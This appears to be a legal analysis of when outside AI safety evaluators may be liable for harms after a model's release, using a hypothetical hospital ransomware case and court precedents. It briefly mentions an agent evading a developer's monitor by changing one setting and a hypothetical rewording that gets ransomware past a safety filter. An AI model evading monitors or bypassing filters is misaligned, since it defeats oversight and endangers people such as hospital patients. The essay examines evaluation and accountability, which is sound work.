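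The architects also pointed to a clause saying that their contract did not benefit any third party. The court replied that the clause, if anything, showed they knew their work would affect future homeowners. Similar wording in an evaluator's contract with a developer would probably not stop a hospital patient from suing the evaluator. The architects' developer had also allegedly known about the defects and hidden them from buyers. That might break the chain of causation, or entitle the architects to recover some of the damages from the developer, but it did not remove the architects' duty.

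The ruling covers only a "principal architect", meaning one who is not subordinate to other design professionals on the project. To explain this limit, the court discussed Weseloh (2004), an earlier case about an engineer who designed two retaining walls for a car dealership. The fee was $1,500 or $2,200. The engineer's client was another engineering firm, which used the design in preparing its own calculations. Part of the walls failed, causing $6 million of damage. The engineer owed the property owner no duty, partly because the work had mainly served the other firm, which had its own expertise. There was also no evidence that the firm had built the walls to the engineer's design without changing it.

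AI evaluators could resemble either the architects or the wall engineer. A large developer employs its own safeguard researchers, who probably know the model better than a team that has tested it for three weeks. If those researchers examined, tested and changed the evaluator's proposal, the evaluator would be closer to the engineer. A startup with nobody qualified to question the proposal would be relying on the evaluator much as the Beacon's owner relied on its architects. A court would probably care most about whether the developer had expertise on the disputed point, since a developer might have hundreds of machine-learning engineers but nobody who knows how criminals break into hospitals.

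The evaluator could still argue that *Beacon* does not fit. California requires architects to pass two exams and complete eight years of training and education to be licensed, while AI evaluation has no comparable license. The architects in *Beacon* also knew roughly how many households they were designing for, but an evaluator can't know how many organizations an attacker will target. The second argument works better against the hospital's claim for lost income than against an injured patient's claim. In two older cases that the court cited with approval, architects owed a duty to a woman who fell on a bus depot staircase with a poor handrail, even though anyone might use a bus depot, and to a construction worker who was electrocuted because the plans did not show underground power lines. But neither case involved a criminal, so the patients would still have to address the attacker's part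 in the harm.

### Inspectors who could not order repairs

The architects designed something, whereas many evaluators mostly look for problems. Workplace safety cases are a closer comparison. Injured workers have often used section 324A, the rule on negligent undertaking, to sue outsiders who inspected a plant but had no power to fix it.

In September 1988 O'Neal Wilson fell from a catwalk with no guardrails at Arkansas Oak Flooring, where he worked. The company had hired a safety consultant, Insurisk, to inspect its facilities and recommend improvements, hoping to contain the cost of its workers' compensation insurance. Insurisk could not carry out its recommendations itself. The trial judge held that it owed Wilson no duty, but the Arkansas Supreme Court reversed in *Wilson v. Rebsamen Insurance* (Imber, 1997).

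Justice Annabelle Clinton Imber wrote that the court could find no case in which the power to make improvements had affected whether a consultant owed workers a duty. Whether the company would have followed a proper warning was a question of causation, which is for the jury. The distinction affects how much a lawsuit costs, because a judge decides whether there was a duty, sometimes before anyone has given evidence. If lack of control matters only to causation, an evaluator with a good defense may have to hand over its files and go through a trial to prove it.

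Insurisk may well have had a good defense. The flooring company's president, a former plant supervisor and Insurisk's own vice president swore that the consultant had recommended guardrails, orally and in writing. The president added that the company had decided against them because of cost and feasibility. But the company's safety manager, who had started a month before the accident, said Insurisk had never told him about the problem. A jury that believed the first three witnesses could conclude that Insurisk had found the danger and reported it, which was all it had agreed to do. Under Imber, the extent of the undertaking sets the extent of the duty.

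A 1993 Arkansas statute gave immunity to consultants who perform certain safety consultations, but only for injuries after July 1 of that year, which was too late to protect Insurisk.

A federal court in Pennsylvania had already taken the same approach in *Santillo v. Chambersburg Engineering Co* (1985), where it thought a jury could blame a consultant for failing to identify dangerous foot switches on a machine. But the court also treated it as settled that a careless inspection does not by itself increase the risk to a worker, so the worker had to show one of the other two links in section 324A.

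In California, a consultant may be liable even if it did not fully take over the employer's safety obligations, according to Severson & Werson. In the case they describe, a dairy had hired its consultant without a written contract. After a tractor killed a young worker, the two sides disagreed about what the consultant had promised to do, and the appeals court left the dispute for trial. A clear written scope might help an AI evaluator avoid a similar dispute.

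Courts have been more sympathetic to insurers that inspect their customers' premises. An insurer has its own reasons to inspect, such as setting premiums and reducing claims. In a 1981 decision published by Justia, the Michigan Supreme Court held that inspecting a customer's building for fire hazards does not in itself show that an insurer has undertaken to provide a fire-prevention service. In another Michigan case, *Watson v. Employers Insurance Co. of Wausau*, the employer had rejected the insurer's suggestions and kept full control of safety measures, so the worker could not show that anyone had relied on the insurer.

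The insurer's wording mattered in the Iowa case *Thompson v. Bohlken*. Travelers had repeatedly told an employer that its inspections were "advisory" and that its reports did not list every hazard. The court held that even if the employer had relied on the inspections, it had no good reason to. AI evaluators often include a similar caution, such as a warning that failing to find a dangerous capability does not prove the model lacks it. Such a caution should help the evaluator against a claim that the developer stopped its own testing because of the report. It would not help much if the evaluator had recommended a specific filter and the filter failed, because the developer would have followed the evaluator's advice.

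Insurers sometimes lose. In *Corson v. Liberty Mutual Insurance*, a New Hampshire case about a factory machine, there was evidence that the insurer had undertaken a special safety service for its customer, so the jury could decide whether it had done the work carelessly.

Advice about efficiency raises a separate problem for claimants. In *Ricci v. Quality Bakers of America Co-Op. Inc* (1983), a federal case from Delaware, the defendant had agreed to advise a bakery company on production, layout and equipment. The court noted that the defendant had not undertaken in the contract to make safety inspections. An evaluator hired only to reduce the number of harmless requests a model refuses could make the same point. The hospital evaluator tested whether the model would help with cyberattacks and advised on safeguards, so its work looks much more like Insurisk's than like the bakery adviser's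 or an insurer's.

### Claims that require control

Lack of control is a much stronger defense for an adviser when control is part of the definition of the wrong. In *Reves v. Ernst & Young* (1993), the US Supreme Court considered RICO, a federal racketeering law that lets private victims recover three times their losses. One provision prohibits people from "conduct[ing] or participat[ing]" in the conduct of an enterprise's affairs through a pattern of racketeering. The accounting firm Arthur Young, which later became part of Ernst & Young, had audited a farming cooperative that owned a plant producing gasohol, a blend of gasoline and alcohol. After the cooperative went bankrupt, holders of its notes sued the firm over how it had handled the plant's value.

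The court ruled for the firm by seven votes to two. It held that to "conduct" an enterprise's affairs, a person must have some part in directing them, by taking part in the enterprise's "operation or management". Arthur Young may have audited badly by not telling the cooperative's board that it should have valued the plant differently, but this did not amount to taking part in management. The court added that outsiders can be liable if they help run the business.

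An honest AI evaluator has little reason to fear RICO, which also requires a pattern of crimes. The case is more useful as a guide to other laws that apply only to those who direct a business. An evaluator that sends a developer a list of weaknesses is not directing the developer's business. If the developer let an embedded evaluator decide which training runs could continue, a claimant would have a better argument that the evaluator had joined the developer's management.

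Securities law contains a similar limit. The Securities and Exchange Commission's Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, forbids anyone to "make" an untrue statement of a material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. Janus Capital Management was the investment adviser to a family of mutual funds whose prospectuses gave the impression that it would curb market timing, a form of rapid trading that harms a fund's other investors. In September 2003 New York's attorney general alleged that Janus had secretly allowed it. Investors pulled out of the funds, and shares in the adviser's parent company fell from $17.68 to $13.50 in under four weeks.

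The parent company's shareholders sued, alleging that the adviser had helped write and distribute the prospectuses. Every officer of the funds was also an officer of the adviser, but the funds had their own board, and the Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the adviser. In the 2011 opinion, available on FindLaw, Justice Clarence Thomas wrote that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. He compared the adviser to a speechwriter, whose words belong to the person who delivers them. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, found this a strange reading of ordinary English. He argued that corporate officials make statements every day that their boards could have stopped, and that several people can make one statement together.

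Many evaluators contribute to documents that developers publish. Suppose an evaluator suggests a paragraph for a system card, the developer edits it and publishes it under its own name, and investors later say it misled them. Under *Janus*, the developer made the statement. The hospital case is different because the evaluator published the summary itself. The court treated attribution as strong evidence of who made a statement, so an evaluator has a weaker defense if it lets a developer quote its conclusions and name it as the source.

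Awkwardly, independence weakens an evaluator's *Janus* defense. METR's October 2026 terms with Anthropic let it publish its assessments without the company's approval, so METR would be the maker of any statement in them. An evaluator that needs the developer's permission to publish has less authority over its findings and therefore a better defense. That would be a poor reason to accept such terms, since liability under the rule requires fraud and an honest evaluator should not need the defense.

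The Supreme Court narrowed the protection in *Lorenzo v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019). Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, had sent investors emails that he knew overstated the value of a company's assets. His boss had supplied the content, so Lorenzo was not the maker of the statements. The court held, six to two, that someone who spreads false statements with intent to defraud can still violate other parts of Rule 10b-5, which prohibit fraudulent schemes and practices.

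An evaluator could therefore be liable under *Lorenzo* for presenting a developer's false safety report to investors if it knew the report was false and meant to deceive them, but not if it was just careless. *Janus* also doesn't protect an adviser from every claim about a client's decision. In the RBC case, the bank was liable for deceiving the directors even though they had the final say over the sale. Hospital patients who sue in negligence don't have to show that the evaluator "made" a statement under Rule 10b-5.

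### Why strict liability usually stops at makers and sellers

American courts widely adopted strict liability for defective products in the 1960s, mainly for businesses that make, sell or otherwise distribute them. These businesses can change a dangerous design or stop selling it. They can also insure against injuries and add the cost to the price. A customer may have no way to find out who made the mistake or how.

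Someone who sells only design advice does not fit this reasoning well. They don't put anything on the market, and they earn the same fee whether the client sells a hundred units or a million. In La Rossa v. Scientific Design (1968), the family of a worker who had died after exposure to vanadium dust sued the firm that had engineered the chemical plant. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability to the firm's professional services. It noted that the case involved no mass-produced goods and no large body of distant consumers who would struggle to trace a product back to its manufacturer. The family could still sue for negligence, as the Beacon's homeowners could.

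The boundary is less clear for outsiders with a stake in sales. Bay Summit v. Shell Oil (1996) concerned leaking plumbing that contained plastic made from Shell's resin. The California Court of Appeal allowed strict liability for a company outside the usual chain of sellers if it benefited directly from sales of the product, played a necessary part in bringing it to consumers, and had substantial influence over how others made or distributed it. An evaluator paid a fixed fee would probably fail the first condition, but one that licensed its filter to the developer for a payment on every request might meet all three.

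Courts also distinguish a product from the information in it. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide which ones they could eat. A federal appeals court refused to treat the book's contents as a product, because strict liability for ideas could discourage people from publishing them. But it accepted earlier decisions that treated aeronautical charts as products, comparing a chart to a compass, and suggested in passing that software might also be a product. A written recommendation to use a narrower filter is like the mushroom book, while a filter that runs inside the developer's system is closer to the chart.

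American courts have not settled whether an AI model is a product. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026, counts software, including AI, as a product. The maker of a defective component, which can also be software, can be liable alongside the manufacturer. An evaluator that only wrote a report has not supplied a component, but one that wrote the filter may have. Only individuals can claim under the directive, so an injured patient in Europe could use it but the hospital could not.

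### From a general warning to working code

An evaluator's advice to a developer can range from a one-sentence warning to a finished piece of software. The more the evaluator specifies, the less the developer has left to decide, as these variations on the hospital case show.

| What the evaluator provides | Example | What the developer still decides |
|---|---|---|
| A general warning | "A skilled attacker may be able to get around the safeguards" | Whether to act, and how |
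| A choice among options | Three possible filters, with test results and a recommendation | Which filter to use |
| A specified threshold | "Block every request that scores above 0.8" | Whether to accept the number |
| Code | A working filter, ready to install | Whether to install it, and how closely to check it |

A general warning is the safest of these for the evaluator. It leaves the developer free to choose a response and, like Insurisk's advice about guardrails, rarely makes the product more dangerous. But it may be too vague to use. When METR's David Rein found that an agent could avoid Anthropic's monitor by changing one setting, Anthropic knew what to fix. If an evaluator found an equally specific flaw but wrote only that "monitoring could be improved", a claimant could argue that the evaluator had never really warned the developer.

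When a developer chooses among options, it matters which one the evaluator favored. Suppose the evaluator described three options, which were keeping the old refusal rule, adopting the narrow filter, or allowing hacking requests only from verified security professionals. If it recommended verification and the developer chose the narrow filter because it was cheaper, the developer's decision is a strong defense for the evaluator. That defense is much weaker if the evaluator recommended the narrow filter, as the architects had recommended fewer ducts. Approving the developer's own idea can carry a similar risk, since the homeowners also complained about windows that the architects had only approved. An evaluator that retests a developer's patch and replies that it "looks fine" could face the same risk.

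The threshold set for a filter can determine how much danger the public faces. Many filters score each request from 0 to 1 for how likely it is to be harmful, and block anything above the threshold. In a hypothetical test, the evaluator tries two thresholds on 1,000 requests from attackers and 1,000 from professional defenders. At 0.5, the filter blocks 970 of the attackers' requests but also 180 of the defenders'. At 0.8, it blocks only 30 of the defenders' requests but just 880 of the attackers'. Raising the threshold therefore lets through 150 more legitimate requests, but it also increases the number of harmful ones let through from 30 to 120.

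If the evaluator recommends 0.8 without showing the developer these figures, it has in effect made that trade itself. The developer technically accepted the number, but the Beacon's owner also accepted the architects' advice on ducts. The evaluator would be in a better position if the developer had insisted on blocking no more than 3% of defenders' requests and asked which threshold would achieve that. The developer would then have chosen how to balance usefulness against risk, although the evaluator would still have to do the calculation competently and report the 120 harmful requests. If the developer's own engineers had repeated the test and settled on 0.75, the evaluator's work would have been more like the wall engineer's.

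An evaluator that writes the filter has built part of the product, so it can hardly claim that it only advised. Similarly, in Stewart v. Cox (1961), which the Supreme Court of California discussed in *Beacon*, a subcontractor carelessly applied the concrete lining of a swimming pool, and escaping water damaged the pool, the lot and the house. The subcontractor was liable to the homeowner even though they had no contract. A developer can review an evaluator's code before installing it, and it may also be careless if it misses a mistake. The patients could then sue the developer as well, but the developer's carelessness would not excuse the evaluator. The evaluator's defense would be weaker still if it also ran the filter on its own computers, because its software would then control which requests reached the model.

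The original hospital evaluator's role falls somewhere between recommending an option and specifying a design. The patients' lawyers would want to know who wrote the list of requests to block. If the evaluator wrote it, and the developer had nobody on staff qualified to judge it and copied it unchanged, the evaluator would look a lot like the Beacon's architects. If the developer's security team wrote the list and the evaluator only commented on a draft, the evaluator could argue that it was subordinate to other experts and owed the patients no duty for the design.

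## Asking what the evaluator knew

An evaluator has a much weaker defense if it knew that the developer's decision was wrongful and helped carry it out. Under the rule on aiding and abetting, a helper can owe damages for someone else's tort even if the helper could not have prevented it. The victim does not have to show that the helper owed them a duty of care, which was the main obstacle to the hospital patients' negligence claim. But the victim must prove what the helper knew, and most bad evaluations are probably just careless.

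### The burglar's bookkeeper

Many American courts follow section 876(b) of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which makes a person liable if they know that someone else's conduct is a breach of duty and give that person substantial assistance or encouragement. The law review article *Concert of Action* explains that the helper does not have to take part in the injurious act. Section 876(c) covers helpers whose own conduct also breaches a duty to the victim, but the article finds that New York courts seem to have ignored or even abandoned that subsection.

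The leading case is Halberstam v. Welch, which a federal appeals court in Washington decided in 1983. Bernard Welch had no job, but he went out most evenings and came home with antiques, jewelry and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in the garage. Linda Hamilton, who lived with him, kept the books for his sales and had buyers make out their checks to her. Her records showed money coming in from customers but none going out to suppliers. Welch eventually killed Michael Halberstam during a break-in.

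Hamilton wasn't present at the killing, and nobody alleged that she knew about it. The court still held her liable for it because she knew that Welch was committing some kind of property crime and helped him profit from it, and violence is a foreseeable result of burglary.

The court set out three requirements. Someone must commit a wrongful act that causes an injury. The helper must be generally aware, at the time of helping, of having a role in something illegal or tortious. And the helper must knowingly and substantially assist the wrong. The court also listed six factors for judging whether the help was substantial:

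| Factor | Hamilton | The hospital evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Nature of the act | Burglary, with its risk of violence | Release of a model that has many lawful uses |
| Amount of help | Turned stolen goods into usable money | Recommended the filter and published a summary |
| Presence | Absent from the break-in | Absent, unless its staff joined the release meeting |
| Relationship | Live-in partner who shared the wealth | Contractor on a fixed fee |
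| State of mind | Knew that Welch was committing property crimes | Depends on what its staff saw and understood |
| Duration | Years | Three weeks, unless the work continued |

The patients would have to decide whose wrong the evaluator assisted. The evaluator had never heard of the attacker, so the patients would probably say the wrong was the developer's careless release of the model. They would then need to prove that the evaluator knew the release was a breach of duty. Knowing that the model was dangerous would not be enough, because the developer might have had other safeguards that the evaluator never saw, such as identity checks on users.

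### Three Supreme Court decisions

On January 1, 2017, a gunman acting for ISIS killed 39 people at a nightclub in Istanbul. Relatives of one victim sued Facebook, Google and Twitter, alleging that the companies knew ISIS used their platforms to recruit and raise money and did too little to stop it. A federal antiterrorism statute lets victims sue anyone who aids and abets such an attack, and Congress had named Halberstam as the framework for deciding these claims.

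In Twitter v. Taamneh, the U.S. Supreme Court (2023) unanimously ruled for the companies, holding that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing". The companies had treated ISIS like their billions of other users and then did not intervene. Failing to stop a wrong rarely counts as aiding and abetting it, although the families would have had a better argument if the companies had owed a separate legal duty to act.

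The court treated knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so a claimant who can show only a little help needs stronger evidence of knowledge. It also did not rule out claims against a business that provides a routine service in an unusual way, and gave the example of a morphine distributor that had mailed far more than the normal amount to an illicit operation.

The plaintiffs also alleged that Google had reviewed and approved ISIS videos before sharing advertising revenue with the people who posted them. The court rejected this claim too, because the plaintiffs had not specified how much money was involved, how many accounts Google had approved or what the videos contained. Anyone who sues an evaluator for approving a release will need similar details. The Adams estate's claim that Microsoft signed off on GPT-4o knowing that testing had been cut short is more specific, but a court applying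 Taamneh would still ask how the sign-off helped the release.

Two years later, in *Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), the court considered Mexico's attempt to hold American gun makers responsible for illegal gun sales. A federal statute bars most lawsuits against gun makers, with an exception for makers that knowingly violate certain laws, according to Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides Smith & Wesson Brands, Inc. v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025). Mexico argued that the exception applied because the makers had aided and abetted the sales. The court unanimously disagreed. Justice Elena Kagan had "little doubt" that the makers knew about some illegal sales, according to Freshfields' *What Exactly Is Aiding and Abetting Anyway*, but Mexico had not adequately alleged that they wanted those sales to succeed. SCOTUSblog reported that she saw "indifference"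 rather than "assistance".

The court reasoned similarly about copyright in March 2026, when it reversed a billion-dollar verdict against the internet provider Cox. Over two years Cox had received more than 163,000 notices of infringement by its customers, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). The court held that Cox would be liable only if it had encouraged infringement or sold a service with no substantial lawful use, so knowing about the infringement was not enough.

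These decisions should reassure evaluators, but state courts do not have to follow them in ordinary tort cases. Taamneh and Smith & Wesson both interpret federal statutes, and Cox is about copyright. *The Twitter decision is about more than the internet*, from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, points to a short separate opinion in Taamneh in which Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson cautioned that the court's general principles might not carry over to other contexts. Mentzer (2025), in *Reading Minds*, reads Taamneh as resting ultimately on the companies' inaction. An evaluator is more active than a social media platform, because it works closely with one client on one product.

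### McKinsey's advice to Purdue

The consulting firm McKinsey had no authority over Purdue Pharma, the maker of the opioid painkiller OxyContin. Between 2004 and 2019, it earned about $93.5 million advising Purdue on 75 projects. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2024), McKinsey admitted knowing that OxyContin was addictive and that a Purdue affiliate and top executives had pleaded guilty in 2007 to crimes over the drug's marketing.

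McKinsey kept working to raise sales anyway. Its consultants had office space down the hallway from Purdue's leadership and joined sales calls. In 2013 and 2014 they helped Purdue choose which doctors its sales staff should visit, including some who wrote 25 times as many OxyContin prescriptions as similar doctors. McKinsey admitted that this targeting had led to unsafe and medically unnecessary prescriptions.

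McKinsey agreed to pay $650 million plus interest. About $323 million of this settled civil claims, $231 million went toward the criminal case, $93.5 million was forfeited fees, and $2 million was for Virginia's Medicaid fraud unit. It had already settled other claims over its Purdue work for $989.9 million, including $642.4 million with the states, five territories and Washington, D.C. The total of about $1.64 billion is more than 17 times what Purdue had paid it.

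*Justice Department Announces Resolution of Criminal and Civil Investigations into McKinsey* lists two charges against the firm's American subsidiary. The charge over its advice, conspiring to aid and abet the misbranding of drugs, was a misdemeanor. The felony charge was for destroying records, because a senior partner had deleted documents about Purdue. An evaluator that deletes embarrassing test logs when it expects an investigation could likewise face criminal charges, even if its advice was defensible.

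The U.S. Department of Justice described its resolution with McKinsey as the first of its kind against a management consulting firm. But it was a settlement, so no judge or jury decided when business advice becomes a crime. Prosecutors agreed to seek dismissal of the charges after five years if McKinsey keeps its promises. Hospital patients could cite the case to show how prosecutors think, but it would not bind a court hearing their claim.

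Some of McKinsey's work resembled an AI evaluator's. When Purdue developed a pill that was harder to crush, McKinsey proposed testing it with a hammer, a spice grinder and a food processor, and trying to dissolve it in coffee and cooking oil. The misbranding charge was about drugs sold without valid prescriptions, which suggests that it arose from the sales advice rather than these tests. An evaluator would be closer to McKinsey's position if it learned that criminals were among a developer's most profitable users and then advised the developer how to attract more of them.

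### Google's support for Character.AI

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company behind the app, its two founders and Google. The founders had developed a conversational model called LaMDA at Google, which refused to release it to the public, citing its safety and fairness policies. After they left to start the company, Google supplied the company with cloud computing but did not run the app.

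In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the aiding-and-abetting claim against Google in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc.* (2025). She held that the claim required actual knowledge, not just negligence or recklessness, but that a claimant could prove knowledge with circumstantial evidence. Garcia, the plaintiff, alleged that Character Technologies' app was built on LaMDA and that Google's own researchers had warned that users might read too much meaning into such a model's words. The judge held that these allegations, if true, could support an inference that Google knew Character Technologies was distributing a defective product.

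She also found that Garcia had alleged enough assistance by Google. She distinguished Taamneh because anyone could use Twitter, whereas Google had tailored its services to one company's needs. Garcia alleged that the app could not have existed without Google's processors. Google argued that nobody can aid and abet a product liability violation, since the maker of a defective product can be liable without knowing about the defect. The judge answered that the helper could still know about it. She separately allowed a claim that Google had supplied a defective component.

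Google replied that it "did not create, design, or manage" the app or any component of it, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. Goldman notes in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that the judge could not consider evidence of what Google or the startup had done after 2021 about the researchers' concerns. If they had fixed the problem, or thought they had, the inference of knowledge might have failed.

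No court will test that evidence unless the case reopens. Google, the founders and Character.AI agreed to settle, according to a January 7, 2026 court filing reported in Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health*. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The earlier order remains one trial judge's view of what Garcia had alleged, and does not establish that Google did anything wrong.

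The part about knowledge should still worry evaluators, because their reports usually describe the model that the developer is about to release, whereas Google's researchers had studied an earlier model. Evaluators are in a stronger position on the question of assistance, because a model needs processors to run but doesn't need an evaluator's report.

### When the developer ignores the warning

Suppose that in the third week, before publishing its summary, the hospital evaluator discovers that a simple rewording gets working ransomware past the new filter in 31 of 40 attempts. It sends the developer the results and recommends restoring the old refusal rule, but the developer releases the model anyway. The contract forbids the evaluator to tell anyone else.

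So far the evaluator has probably not aided and abetted anything. It recommended the filter before it knew about the flaw, and a helper must have the required knowledge at the time of helping. It then tried to prevent the release. Its earlier advice might have been negligent, but a court following Taamneh would probably not treat its silence afterwards as assistance.

Continued paid work is a problem only if it helps with the wrongful release. Accepting the last installment of the fee does not help with the release, and neither does testing an unrelated model. A contract to repair the filter would normally reduce the danger, although the evaluator should refuse it if it realizes the developer wants the contract mainly as an excuse to keep selling the model unrepaired. Advice on marketing the model to people who want fewer restrictions would be much closer to what McKinsey did.

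Publishing the original summary would be the worst choice. The evaluator would know that its claim to have found no evidence of reliable help was false and that the developer could use it to reassure customers. A claimant could then allege fraud as well as aiding and abetting. If the summary was already public, the evaluator should correct or withdraw it. American fraud law can require a business to correct an earlier statement that it learns is misleading, at least when dealing with someone who is relying on it.

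### Whether the evaluator must warn anyone else

The best-known duty to warn comes from Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a patient at a university hospital, had told his psychologist that he intended to kill a young woman. The psychologist alerted the campus police, who briefly detained Poddar. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, and he killed her about two months later. The California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or should know, that a patient seriously threatens someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, even if this means breaking a confidence.

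The duty rests on the relationship between therapist and patient, and an evaluator has no relationship with a future attacker. The same court also limited the duty in Thompson v. County of Alameda (1980). A county released a young offender who had said he would kill some child in the neighborhood, and within a day he killed one. The court held that the county had no duty to warn local parents because he had not threatened an identifiable victim. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, and the evaluator could not know which of them, if any, an attacker would choose.

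A 1985 opinion by California's attorney general fits the evaluator better. It concerned an engineer who inspects a building and finds an imminent risk of serious injury, but the client plans no repairs and wants the finding kept secret. The attorney general concluded that a registered engineer must warn the occupants or, if that isn't feasible, notify building officials or another appropriate authority. Courts can give such an opinion weight but don't have to follow it. The opinion also relies on a licensed profession and an official with power over unsafe buildings, and AI evaluation has no equivalent of either.

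Other courts may expect less. The engineering firm that measured emissions at the Reading beryllium plant told the owners but not the neighbors, and the trial court still ruled for the firm. An AI evaluator that gives its client a clear written warning has probably done all that current American tort law requires, unless it promised more. If courts extend the duty, requiring a confidential report to a government agency would be more practical than requiring a public warning, which could show attackers how to defeat the filter.

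### Breaking a promise of secrecy

An evaluator with no duty to warn outsiders may still want to warn them, but its contract may prevent it. In the English case W v Egdell (1990), lawyers for a man detained in a secure hospital after killing five people hired a psychiatrist, Henry Egdell, to support his application for release. Egdell found that the patient had a continuing interest in homemade bombs. The lawyers dropped the application and did not share the report, so Egdell sent it to the hospital, and a copy reached the government.

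The patient sued for breach of confidence and lost. The Court of Appeal held that the danger to the public justified the disclosure, though one judge added that Egdell could not have sold the report to a newspaper. An evaluator in England could use the case to defend a confidential warning to a responsible authority. The danger would have to be real and serious. The case permits such a warning but does not require one.

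American courts can also refuse to enforce a secrecy clause that conflicts with public policy, but evaluators would find it hard to predict when a court will do so. The Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals, including contractors, who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The Act would not help an evaluator if the developer's release was reckless but legal, and its immunity covers trade secret claims, not every claim for breach of contract.

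Whistleblower laws have similar gaps. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, stops developers from using contracts to silence certain employees who report catastrophic risks to the authorities. But it protects a developer's employees, so an outside evaluator's staff probably can't rely on it. The law also defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The $40 million attack on the hospital would fall far below the financial threshold. The EU's whistleblower directive also covers contractors and people working under them, but it protects only reports of breaches of certain laws.

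### The accountants' procedure

Accountants who audit American public companies have clearer instructions. Congress added section 10A to the Securities Exchange Act in 1995, and it sets out what an auditor must do on finding signs of an illegal act:

1. The auditor works out whether an illegal act is likely to have occurred and how it might affect the accounts. Unless the matter is clearly inconsequential, it tells management and makes sure that the board's audit committee knows.
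2. If the act has a material effect on the accounts, the company has not taken proper action, and the auditor expects this to lead to a modified opinion or its resignation, it reports to the full board.
3. The board has one business day to notify the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and send the auditor a copy of the notice.
4. If the copy does not arrive in time, the auditor has one more business day to send its own report to the SEC, even if it resigns.

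The statute also protects auditors from private lawsuits over what they say in that report. An AI evaluator gets no such protection for warning a regulator, and in most cases no law specifies which regulator it should warn. Section 10A would not solve this problem even if it applied to evaluators, because it covers illegal acts that affect a company's accounts, and releasing a dangerous model may be neither illegal nor material to them.

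An evaluator can negotiate a similar procedure before it starts work. The contract could let it report an unresolved danger to the independent board committee that the White House accord requires, and then to a named government agency if the committee does not respond within a set time. It could also let the evaluator resign and say publicly that it has resigned. These terms would make it easier to show that the evaluator opposed a reckless release. But if the evaluator never used its right to report the danger, the patients' lawyers would ask why.

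## Deciding which investors and customers may rely on the report

A wrong safety report can cost people money without injuring them. After the attack on the hospital, a fund that had invested in the developer might find its shares worth half as much, and a software company that had built its product on the model might lose customers. Both would say they had trusted the evaluator's summary. Courts let far fewer people sue in negligence over purely financial losses like these than over injuries. The claimant normally has to show that it relied on the report and was entitled to. The hospital probably couldn't show reliance, because nobody there had read the summary.

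### The rubber importer's balance sheet

Fred Stern & Co. imported rubber and borrowed heavily to pay for it. The accounting firm Touche, Niven certified that the company was worth about $1.07 million at the end of 1923, but it was insolvent, and its books included more than $700,000 of invented customer debts. Touche knew that Stern would show the balance sheet to banks, creditors and stockholders, according to Quimbee's *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, a summary for law students. The firm supplied 32 numbered copies without knowing who would get them. One reached Ultramares, a finance company, which lent Stern money and lost it when Stern collapsed in January 1925.

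In *Ultramares Corporation v. Touche*, New York's highest court dismissed Ultramares's negligence claim against the auditors. Cardozo (1931) feared that a careless mistake would expose accountants to "liability in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". But he let Ultramares pursue a fraud claim, because a jury might find that the auditors' grounds were too weak for them to have genuinely believed what they certified.

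Nine years earlier, in Glanzer v. Shepard, Cardozo had ruled for a buyer of beans against a public weigher. The seller had hired the weigher, who overstated the weight by about 5% and gave the buyer a copy of the weight certificate. The weigher knew that this buyer would rely on the certificate when paying for those beans.

An evaluator that sends a bank its findings on one model, for one loan, is in much the same position as the weigher. One that posts a summary online is closer to Touche. Cardozo's worry about indeterminate time applies even more strongly to that evaluator, because a balance sheet describes a single date, whereas a developer may change its model every few weeks while the summary stays online.

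### Three tests for careless statements

American states have since developed three main tests. New York's is the strictest, and lawyers call it near-privity because it requires a relationship close to a contract. Under Credit Alliance v. Arthur Andersen (1985), the accountant must have known that the client would use the report for a particular purpose and that a known party would rely on it. The accountant must also have done something that linked the accountant to that party, such as dealing with the party directly.

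Many more states follow section 552 of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which covers people who, in the course of their business, carelessly supply false information to guide others in theirs. The supplier is liable to the person they meant to guide, or to a limited group that they knew their client would pass the information to, even if they don't know the name of everyone in the group. The loss must come from the transaction the supplier had in mind or one substantially like it.

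A few courts went further and protected anyone whose reliance was reasonably foreseeable. New Jersey's supreme court did so in Rosenblum v. Adler (1983), but the state legislature replaced that rule with a much narrower one in 1995.

The tests give different answers for three people who might lose money after relying on a careless report:

| Claimant | Near-privity | Section 552 | Foreseeability |
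|---|---|---|---|
| A bank that questioned the evaluator about the report before lending | Probably can sue | Can sue | Can sue |
| One of five funds considering the developer's next financing round, which the evaluator knew would see the report but never dealt with | Probably cannot | Can sue | Can sue |
| A stranger who bought shares after finding the summary online | Cannot | Probably cannot | Probably can |

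California chose section 552 in Bily v. Arthur Young (1992). Osborne Computer, which made one of the first portable computers, was preparing to sell shares to the public in 1983. Arthur Young had approved accounts showing a small profit for 1982, and several investors bought in before the offering. Their expert later said that the company had lost more than $3 million in 1982. Osborne was bankrupt by September 1983, and a jury awarded the investors $4.3 million for Arthur Young's negligence.

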